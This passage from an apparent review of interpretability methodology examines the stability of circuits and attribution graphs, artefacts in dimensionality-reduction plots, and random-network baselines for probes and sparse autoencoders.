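Experiments on the original model provide better evidence than the graphs alone. For the Dallas prompt, the real graph contained a path through Texas latents and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the latents before measuring any effects, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the result. This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much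 the shortcut contributes.

With attention fixed, suppressing a latent is almost certain to weaken the latents it feeds directly, because the experiment uses the same connection weights as the graph. Observing this therefore does little to confirm the graph. Effects further along the path, and on the model's answer, are a real test of it. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported sizes are probably somewhat inflated. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how strongly latents influence one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing them.

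### Changing the pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested how much an attribution graph depends on its thresholds by pruning the same graph with nine settings. Some settings kept few nodes and many edges, while others kept many nodes and few edges. Parekh compared the results using the Jaccard index, the overlap formula from Network Dissection, applied to edges instead of pixels.

The average overlap between two settings was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two graphs with 100 edges each would have an overlap of 0.33 if they shared about 50 edges.

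The stronger edges were much more stable. The edges that survived all nine settings carried 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. The graphs therefore differed mostly in their weak edges, which count as much as strong ones in the Jaccard index. When Parekh copied the stable nodes' activations from one prompt into another, the output shifted towards the first prompt's answer about three times as much as it did with an equal number of random nodes. All the prompts were short factual questions, so graphs of more complicated behaviour may be less stable.

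*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the whole procedure for finding a circuit by running 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the scoring method, the measure of success and the threshold. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%.

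Differences in size explain part of this. The full graph has 32,491 edges, and the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit with 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger one contains all 10 edges.

Circuit size also affected where the behaviour appeared to take place. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short description of the behaviour's location in the network and the number of components involved. About 48% of the descriptions placed the behaviour in early layers and 44% in late ones. For the circuits with the fewest components, 74% of the descriptions placed it in late layers, while for those with the most, 84% placed it in early layers. A researcher could therefore reverse the conclusion by choosing a different circuit size. For large circuits, the description may reveal little about the model, because random circuits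 of 1,000 edges or more all received the same description.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, pairs of circuits pointed to different parts of the network 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real, but a single diagram is weak evidence about where the behaviour takes place. These numbers come from one small model and one task.

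### Resampling the data

Many automated methods estimate the effect of each edge because measuring every edge exactly is slow. To measure one edge, a researcher replaces the information passing along it with the information from a corrupted prompt and records the change in the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the output's gradient. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted versions.

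Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are. Even the exact scores in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. As with the brain maps, a threshold turns small differences in these noisy averages into a different diagram.

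The researchers applied EAP-IG to three standard tasks in three models. They repeatedly resampled the original examples with replacement and searched for the circuit each time. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, meaning that two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The overlap was 0.79 for newly generated data and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test covered only two of the three tasks.

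Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. Six of the circuits, including the typical one, disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But the other five had overlaps with the typical circuit ranging from 0.09 to 0.57. The error rate therefore could not be used to choose between these six diagrams.

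For IOI in the same model, overlaps were as low as 0.07, but this is less worrying than it looks. The circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so a researcher should have rejected them for poor performance before considering their stability.

A circuit can change with the examples used to find it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled data sets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees of stability.

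### Testing a circuit against random ones

A stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits for three properties:

- Preservation: the circuit should do the task as well as the full model, so each should beat the other on about half of the examples.
- Localization: after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
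- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit. Shi and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into artificial models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
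| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (predicting a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

These standards are strict, and a circuit that fails them can still be meaningful. Passing the preservation or localization test can also be weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant difference or relationship. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences or relationships.

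Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% of the model's size. This is less surprising than it sounds, because if a circuit needs 20 particular edges, a random selection of 90% of the model's edges would include all of them only about 12% of the time. The result does show that the published circuits contain edges that random selection usually misses. But they also contain unnecessary edges, since removing about half the edges from the greater-than circuit and a fifth from the IOI circuit had little effect on performance.

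Removing a circuit can give misleading evidence of its importance. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a similar prompt did more damage than replacing activations throughout the model. The effect disappeared when the researchers zeroed the activations instead, so it came from the method of removal.

Some tests also evaluate a larger circuit than the one in the diagram. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of keeping every outgoing edge of each selected node. If a diagram shows two of a head's 100 outgoing connections, the test runs with all 100. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A similar problem can occur inside a node. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that coarser methods mark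 components as important even though many of the neurons inside them are irrelevant to the task.

### When two circuits are equally good

Suppose a network has an input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

A common faithfulness test keeps the proposed circuit, sets everything else to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. If a researcher keeps only A, then Y = X OR 0, which equals X. Keeping only B gives the same result. Both circuits pass with perfect accuracy, so the published diagram could show either A or B. The circuit with both units also passes and is the only one that shows the whole mechanism, but it fails a test of minimality because either unit can be removed without changing the output.

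Scoring each unit by removing it alone also gives a wrong answer. Removing either A or B changes nothing because the other still works, so both score zero and pruning would remove both.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found a similar problem in cross-layer transcoders. Most latents had no effect when removed one at a time, which the paper attributes to redundancy. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 latents per graph had any effect on average. A method that ranked latents by this effect had to order the rest at random, so its larger circuits included latents chosen by chance.

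More interventions can determine which explanation of the example is correct. The table shows the value of Y when X is 1, for the real network and three other explanations.

| Intervention | Real network: A or B | Only A matters | Only B matters | Y needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

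Setting A to 0 rules out "only A" and "both needed", because the real output stays at 1. Setting B to 0 rules out "only B". Setting both to 0 checks for a third pathway, which would have kept the output at 1.

A different faithfulness test would also have exposed the one-unit circuits. A researcher can give B the value it would have had with the opposite input, instead of setting it to zero. When X is 0, B becomes 1 and Y is wrong, so the circuit with only A fails half the time, while the circuit with both units still passes.

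Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have helped, because the example has no sampling noise, the two inputs cover every possible case, and each circuit is exactly 100% accurate. A and B would still be tied with a stricter threshold or more examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and distinguishes it from estimation error, which standard statistics can address. When the problem arises because several pathways are each sufficient on their own, the remedy is more targeted interventions.

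Those interventions quickly require a lot of compute. The 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B form 21,528 pairs, and testing every combination of heads would be impossible. Researchers can still test the pairs or groups they suspect can compensate for each other. Such cases are probably common, since Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they examined.

Redundancy also complicates the usual response to instability, which is to keep only the edges that appear in every run. If a method finds A in half its runs and B in the other half, the shared circuit contains neither. The disagreement between runs, which can be mistaken for noise, is evidence that the network has two pathways.

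Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of such interchangeable circuits in five Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence. The researchers searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens and got different diagrams. But the extra edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, so the different diagrams don't necessarily mean that the models handle rare tokens in a special way. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

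Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens but kept the same search method, while Mahale changed the method itself and included many circuits with only ten edges. Different diagrams can therefore represent either equivalent circuits or circuits that behave differently, and researchers have to run the circuits on the same inputs to find out which. To check that their comparison could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the comparison showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and behaviour.

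## Two-dimensional projections of activations

Papers often use a scatter plot of a network's activations to support a claim about what the network represents. Each dot is one text or token, and its position reduces thousands of activation values to two. True statements might form one cloud and false ones another, or the days of the week might form a circle. But random numbers can also produce separate clouds, tight clusters and smooth curves, depending on how the researcher chooses the two axes.

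### How the methods work

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. After subtracting the average activation, it picks the unit vector w that maximizes the variance of w·x, where x is an activation. Each later component maximizes the remaining variance while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. A plot usually shows components 1 and 2. Dots that are far apart in the plot represent activations that are also far apart in the full space, because projection can shrink distances but never stretch them. Dots that overlap may still be far apart in the dimensions not shown. If the two components account for 15% of the variance, the plot leaves out the other 85%.

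t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together instead. It converts the distances from each point i into similarities:

similarity of j to i ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

t-SNE then moves dots on the page until the similarities between them, calculated with a related formula, match the originals as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity determines σᵢ and is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting graph on the page. Neither method preserves distances, but according to the review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP arguably keeps more of the overall layout than t-SNE and can handle larger data sets.

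### Separating any two groups

PCA ignores labels, so it is some evidence of a real difference if true and false statements separate along its first two components. A supervised axis, which the researcher fits using the labels, doesn't provide this evidence. Suppose there are n texts with d activations each, and the researcher wants every text in group A to land at +1 and every text in group B at −1. The direction w has to satisfy n equations with d unknowns:

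w·xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1 to n

If activations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts, and no text's activations are a weighted sum of the others', some linear projection will fit any set of labels exactly. With 200 texts and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, a researcher could assign labels by tossing a coin and still draw two perfectly separated groups, though new texts would land on either side at random.

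The problem can persist even when there are more texts than dimensions. If the groups only have to fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, a theorem by Thomas Cover gives the share of random labellings that some direction can separate. With 2,304 dimensions, that share is nearly 100% for 4,000 texts and 50% for 4,610.

Even a simple supervised axis can separate groups whose activations are pure noise. Suppose two groups each contain m texts, each text's activation consists of d independent random numbers, and a researcher projects the activations onto the line joining the two group averages. The gap between the groups will be about √(2d/m) standard deviations. With 2,304 dimensions and 100 texts per group, that is 6.8, so the groups will hardly ever overlap. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the gap. If they varied equally along only 50, the gap would be about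 1 standard deviation. Plotting held-out texts on the same axis removes this gap.

### Searching for the best pair of components

Researchers can also plot many pairs of principal components and publish the clearest plot. Ten components give 45 pairs, and 50 give 1,225. If direction and starting point don't matter, seven weekdays placed at random around a centre have 360 possible circular orders, one of which is calendar order. Twelve months have about 20 million such orders. The table gives the chance of finding at least one plot in calendar order, assuming the plots are independent.

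| Components searched | Pairs | Seven weekdays in order | Twelve months in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3% | 0.00005% |
| 10 | 45 | 12% | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 97% | 0.006% |

A correctly ordered circle of weekdays found after a long search is therefore weak evidence that the order isn't due to chance, while a correctly ordered circle of months is strong evidence. Requiring even spacing as well would make accidental circles rarer.

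The clearest pair of components can also show real structure that the default plot misses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plots several pairs from one network trained on clock-like arithmetic. Components 1 and 2 form a circle, as do components 3 and 4, but components 1 and 3 form a tangled curve. The two components in each circle have the same frequency, while the tangled curve mixes two frequencies. Publishing all the pairs lets readers see this difference, which a single circle would not show.

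### Curves from random data

PCA can produce smooth curves without any search. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another, even if the signals don't oscillate. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that slow waves are an efficient way to describe smooth data. Very different data sets can therefore have similar components, and a plot of one component against another often has a shape that seems meaningful.

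A random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, shows how tidy the result can be. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long walk in many dimensions traces Lissajous curves, the looping patterns made by plotting one wave against another. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, the first two components, apart from their scale, are

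x = cos(πt) and y = cos(2πt) = 2x² − 1

The plotted curve is a parabola. The two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, so readers could not tell from a caption reporting that the plot captures 76% of the variance whether the curve was a real finding. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tracked the weights of ResNet-50, an image network, during training. The variance was spread across the components much as in a random walk with a steady drift.

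The same curve could appear in a plot that follows a token's residual stream through a language model. If the layers' updates were independent and about equal in size, the path would turn halfway through the network, around layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B. A reader might conclude that the model switches at that layer from understanding the text to predicting the next word. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that random-walk behaviour across layers means the researcher has found no pattern in the processing.

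Shuffling can expose such curves. Neuroscientists had reported that the activity of groups of neurons rotates during reaching movements. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, and the PCA plots still showed rotation. The rotation therefore did not depend on how different neurons responded to the same condition.

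Other measurements can help show that a curve is real. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in its plots of training could be Lissajous artefacts, and accepts them as real only because the models' errors on unfamiliar data follow the same trend. Comparing components also helps, because phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest explaining the most variance, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). That paper's own plots, from a network trained on nuclear physics, show a split between even and odd numbers of protons, which smoothness alone would not produce.

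### Clusters that depend on the settings

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. One dataset was 500 points drawn from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clusters, although the data had none. At 30, the points were spread almost evenly.

t-SNE can also misrepresent the sizes of real clusters and the distances between them. One cluster that was ten times as spread out as another appeared about the same size, because t-SNE adjusts σᵢ to the local density. In another test, three clusters contained 50 points each, and one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this difference well, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the difference in spacing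 correctly.

t-SNE can even draw a ring that isn't there. When a tight group sat inside a much wider one in 50 dimensions, a perplexity of 50 arranged the outer group in a circle. Its points were all about equally far from the inner group, but they did not lie along a loop. Repeating a run can help to detect some artefacts. Five runs on a knotted loop gave clearly different pictures at a perplexity of 2 and essentially identical ones at 50. However, a stable picture can still have misleading sizes and distances.

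### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists, who use these methods to plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes, have debated them at length. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in t-SNE and UMAP plots. Typically, fewer than about 14 of the 30 matched (an average mismatch above 0.7, where 1 means no shared neighbours). For groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the full data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as large in the plots.

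They calculated that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells within 20% of its true value would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure comes from a guarantee that covers any data set, so a particular one may need fewer dimensions, but two will rarely be enough.

The distortions changed the conclusions a reader would draw. UMAP with 5 neighbours showed groups of cells that seemed to exist in only one experimental condition, but some of those differences disappeared with 50 neighbours. Two methods for merging data sets mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, yet UMAP made one look successful and the other look like a failure. When Chari and Pachter added random points to a UMAP fitted on real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. An interpretability researcher could be misled in the same way by fitting UMAP to one model's activations and using it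 to plot another's.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the resulting plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures, because t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve distances. Lause and colleagues instead tested whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot predicted its type. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and for two-component PCA. The cell types came partly from earlier clustering, which could have biased the test, so they repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

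The two sides' measurements are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that the plots kept fewer than 40% of a cell's exact neighbours, but the new neighbours were usually cells of the same type. They agree that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for quantitative analysis. They still recommend the plots for suggesting hypotheses to test in the full data. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for exploration.

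Lause and colleagues have the better argument about known groups, which usually stay together in two-dimensional projections. But their accuracy test starts from groups that exist, so it can't show that every visible cluster is a real group. Wattenberg and colleagues' plots of random data showed clusters that did not correspond to real groups. A t-SNE plot of activations coloured by a known label is therefore more trustworthy than one in which the researcher finds clusters and then names them.

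### The circle of weekdays

One of the best-tested visualizations in language-model research shows the days of the week in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and applied PCA to the reconstructions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the projection for one group showed the days of the week in calendar order, and the projection for another showed the months.

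The researchers plotted whichever components looked most circular, usually the second and third. By the earlier calculation, a search of all ten pairs among five components would find seven weekdays in order by chance about 3% of the time. They also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how poorly each split into simpler parts, averaging over several pairs of components so that the score did not depend on the chosen plot. The weekday group ranked 9th and the months 28th. When the same measures were combined another way, the weekdays ranked 8th and the months 105th, so the support for the months was less stable.

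Ordinary language statistics would also produce a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) showed that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. In a table of such counts, each row is a shifted copy of the row above, and the principal components of any such table are waves around the year. Plotting the two slowest waves against each other gives a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof to other symmetries, which produce other shapes. The circle therefore reflects something real the model has learned, but it could exist even if the model never used it. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", when guessing would get about 7.

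Engels and colleagues tested whether better models use the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. For each model, the researchers reduced the activations on the weekday's token to five components to avoid overfitting, then fitted a circle to them. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation did.

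They also repeated the intervention in Mistral using the plane from the SAE search, which they had found without using these questions. Activations from the questions formed a circle in that plane too. At layer 8, the intervention put the new answer's score 2.01 above the original's, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the questions. When they used each one at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than the picture, because a plane chosen only for its appearance would be unlikely to control answers to new prompts.

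Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the circle on ordinary web text. They fitted a plane to 16,879 excerpts ending in a weekday and plotted another 32,799. The dots for each day were widely scattered, at 0.65 of the circle's radius. To find out why, they replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, so the days kept their arrangement on new data despite the messy raw plot.

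A smooth ring drawn through the seven clusters of days suggests intermediate times that the model does not seem to store there. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large push out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

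The circle also doesn't show how the model calculates its answers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has circular representations of months but adds in base 10. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues' interventions, because changing the starting day should change the answer whether the model moves around a circle or adds ordinary numbers.

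## Baselines from random networks and random features

Word statistics alone can produce a circle of months, and text can produce other patterns in a network's activations even if the network has learned nothing. Repeating the analysis on a null baseline can show where a pattern comes from. Each baseline removes something different, so a result can easily beat one and fail against another.

### What each baseline removes

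Suppose a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from one layer of a trained network with 80% accuracy. The same procedure gets 50% with shuffled labels. With the correct labels, it gets 74% on a network with random weights and 76% on the trained network's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The 30-point lead over shuffled labels shows that the activations predict sentiment. The 6-point lead over the random network measures what training added, and the 4-point lead over the embeddings measures what the layers added. A caption that reports only the 30-point lead greatly overstates the layer's contribution.

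| Baseline | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | Do the activations predict the label at all? |
| Control task | The trained network, the texts and the probe | Could the probe have memorized an answer for each word? |
| All weights random | The architecture and the texts | Does the result require any training? |
| Weights from before training | The architecture, the texts and the original starting weights | Did training change the result? |
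| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network has learned about single tokens | Did the layers learn anything more? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early | When in training does the result appear? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Are the individual neurons special? |
| SAE with frozen random parts | The trained network and the rest of the SAE | Does the SAE's score depend on what those parts learned? |

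*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of these baselines and asks researchers to report which one they used.

A control task checks the probe rather than the network. To test a probe for parts of speech, a researcher assigns each word a random tag, keeps that tag wherever the word appears, and retrains the probe. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorizing words. If it gets 97% of the real tags right and 92% of the random ones, most of its accuracy may come from memorization, but if it gets only 40% of the random ones, memorization can't explain the result. Shuffling the labels would miss this problem because the same word would get different tags in different places, leaving the probe nothing to memorize.

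Randomly rotating the activations makes each new axis a mixture of all the old neurons. If the top texts for the new axes look as coherent as those for real neurons, as they did for random directions in BERT, the neurons are not special. But rotation is useless as a baseline for PCA or an ordinary linear probe, because the best directions rotate with the data and the results stay the same.

### Counting the random networks that do as well

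Random networks differ from one another, so a single one is a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. A researcher creates B random networks, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of nulls at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

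The formula counts the trained network along with the B random ones. If training makes no difference to the score, each of the B + 1 networks is equally likely to rank first, so the trained one does so with probability 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator is the trained network. Without it, a network that beat 20 random ones would have a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons can't justify.

The test is valid for any number of random networks, B, but B limits how small p can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. This limit matters when a figure covers many layers. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer, because it gives one p-value for the whole search.

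According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this test eliminates all dead-salmon artefacts if the baseline randomizes all the weights. That claim is slightly too strong, since up to 5% of untrained networks would still pass at the 0.05 level.

For SAEs, even 20 baselines take a lot of compute, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one high-end GPU, so training 20 at that rate would take ten days.

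### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

To test for sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over the tokens in each of 1,000 IMDb sentences, trained a linear probe at every layer, and tested the probes with ten-fold cross-validation. The probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random networks. At the usual 0.05 level, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

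BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its lead over the random networks tended to grow in the later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed that lead. Words like "awful" also predict sentiment well on their own, so a trained network has little room to do better.

The second task was to predict each token's part of speech in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard data set. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only these layers did significantly better than the random networks, and that lead was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about part of speech. Even a random network gives "table" a fairly consistent vector, so a probe can learn from its training sentences that "table" is usually a noun. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore focuses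 on the trained network's lead over the random ones.

In the third experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the baseline kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains, of about 0.45, perhaps because pieces of names such as "San" hint at a region. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the gap reached about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

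A lead of 25 standard deviations over the random networks can still be small in absolute terms. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.003, the lead would be 0.075.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. This claim requires comparing the trained layers with both the random layers and the embeddings, because random layers destroy some of the information they receive. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random layers' 0.38 but still fall short of the embeddings' 0.45.

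### SAEs trained on random networks

In probing, a person supplies the labels. An SAE finds its own units, and a language model then describes them, so the procedure has more freedom to turn up something that looks meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested it on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

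- the trained model
- a model with all its weights drawn at random, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar model that keeps the trained embeddings
- the model's actual weights from before training
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it appears

For each SAE, the researchers chose 100 latents at random. The language model Llama 3.1 70B described each latent and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether the marks in a text were on the right tokens. The researchers summarized its answers as an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

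For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The control shows that the judge does not give high scores to everything. The control's random vectors carry no information about the text, so no description could predict the activations. The random networks still represent each token consistently, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe.

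Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. If pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents respond to ideas that many different words can express. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

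| Version | Auto-interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | Similar to trained, especially in large models | Low |
| Noise control | Near chance | High at every layer |

Neither column is enough by itself, since the noise control also has high entropy. Only the trained models combine high entropy in later layers with good scores. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary. They calculated entropy from each latent's top examples, so the analysis gives little information about weaker activations.

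In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. This may be partly because their SAEs had too few latents to give every token in the vocabulary its own. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest, while the vocabulary stayed at about 50,000 tokens.

The type of randomization also mattered. By several measures, the trained model was closer to the models with newly drawn weights than to its own state before training. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the new weights have the same scale as the trained ones, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A baseline that uses the original starting weights can therefore make training look more important than it is.

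An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues report entropy results that suggest SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and they do not claim otherwise.

### Structure that comes from the text

A latent that fires on "Paris" in a random network is not an illusion. The word is in the text, the activations carry it, and the label is correct. Heap and colleagues show with simple algebra why random layers can preserve such structure. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the directions they stand for. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

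Wx = (WD)z

The random layer leaves the same few entries of z active and changes only their directions, so an SAE can often find them after the layer as well as before it.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the researchers tested with a small random network. SAEs could describe its outputs with fairly few active latents even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add some sparse structure as well as preserving what is already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

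A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model.

This is a good defence of the labels, but it doesn't support the usual claim that the model has learned the concepts they name. A latent can respond to the word "Paris" even in a random network. To show that the model has learned a concept of Paris, we need evidence that a random network does not provide, such as a response to "the French capital".

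If most of the structure in random networks comes from the text, trained networks should show clearly more structure than random ones when the text doesn't name the concept. A knight fork in chess is such a concept, because it depends on the positions of several pieces and no single token in a list of moves stands for it. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which is consistent with the gap in the smallest Pythia models.

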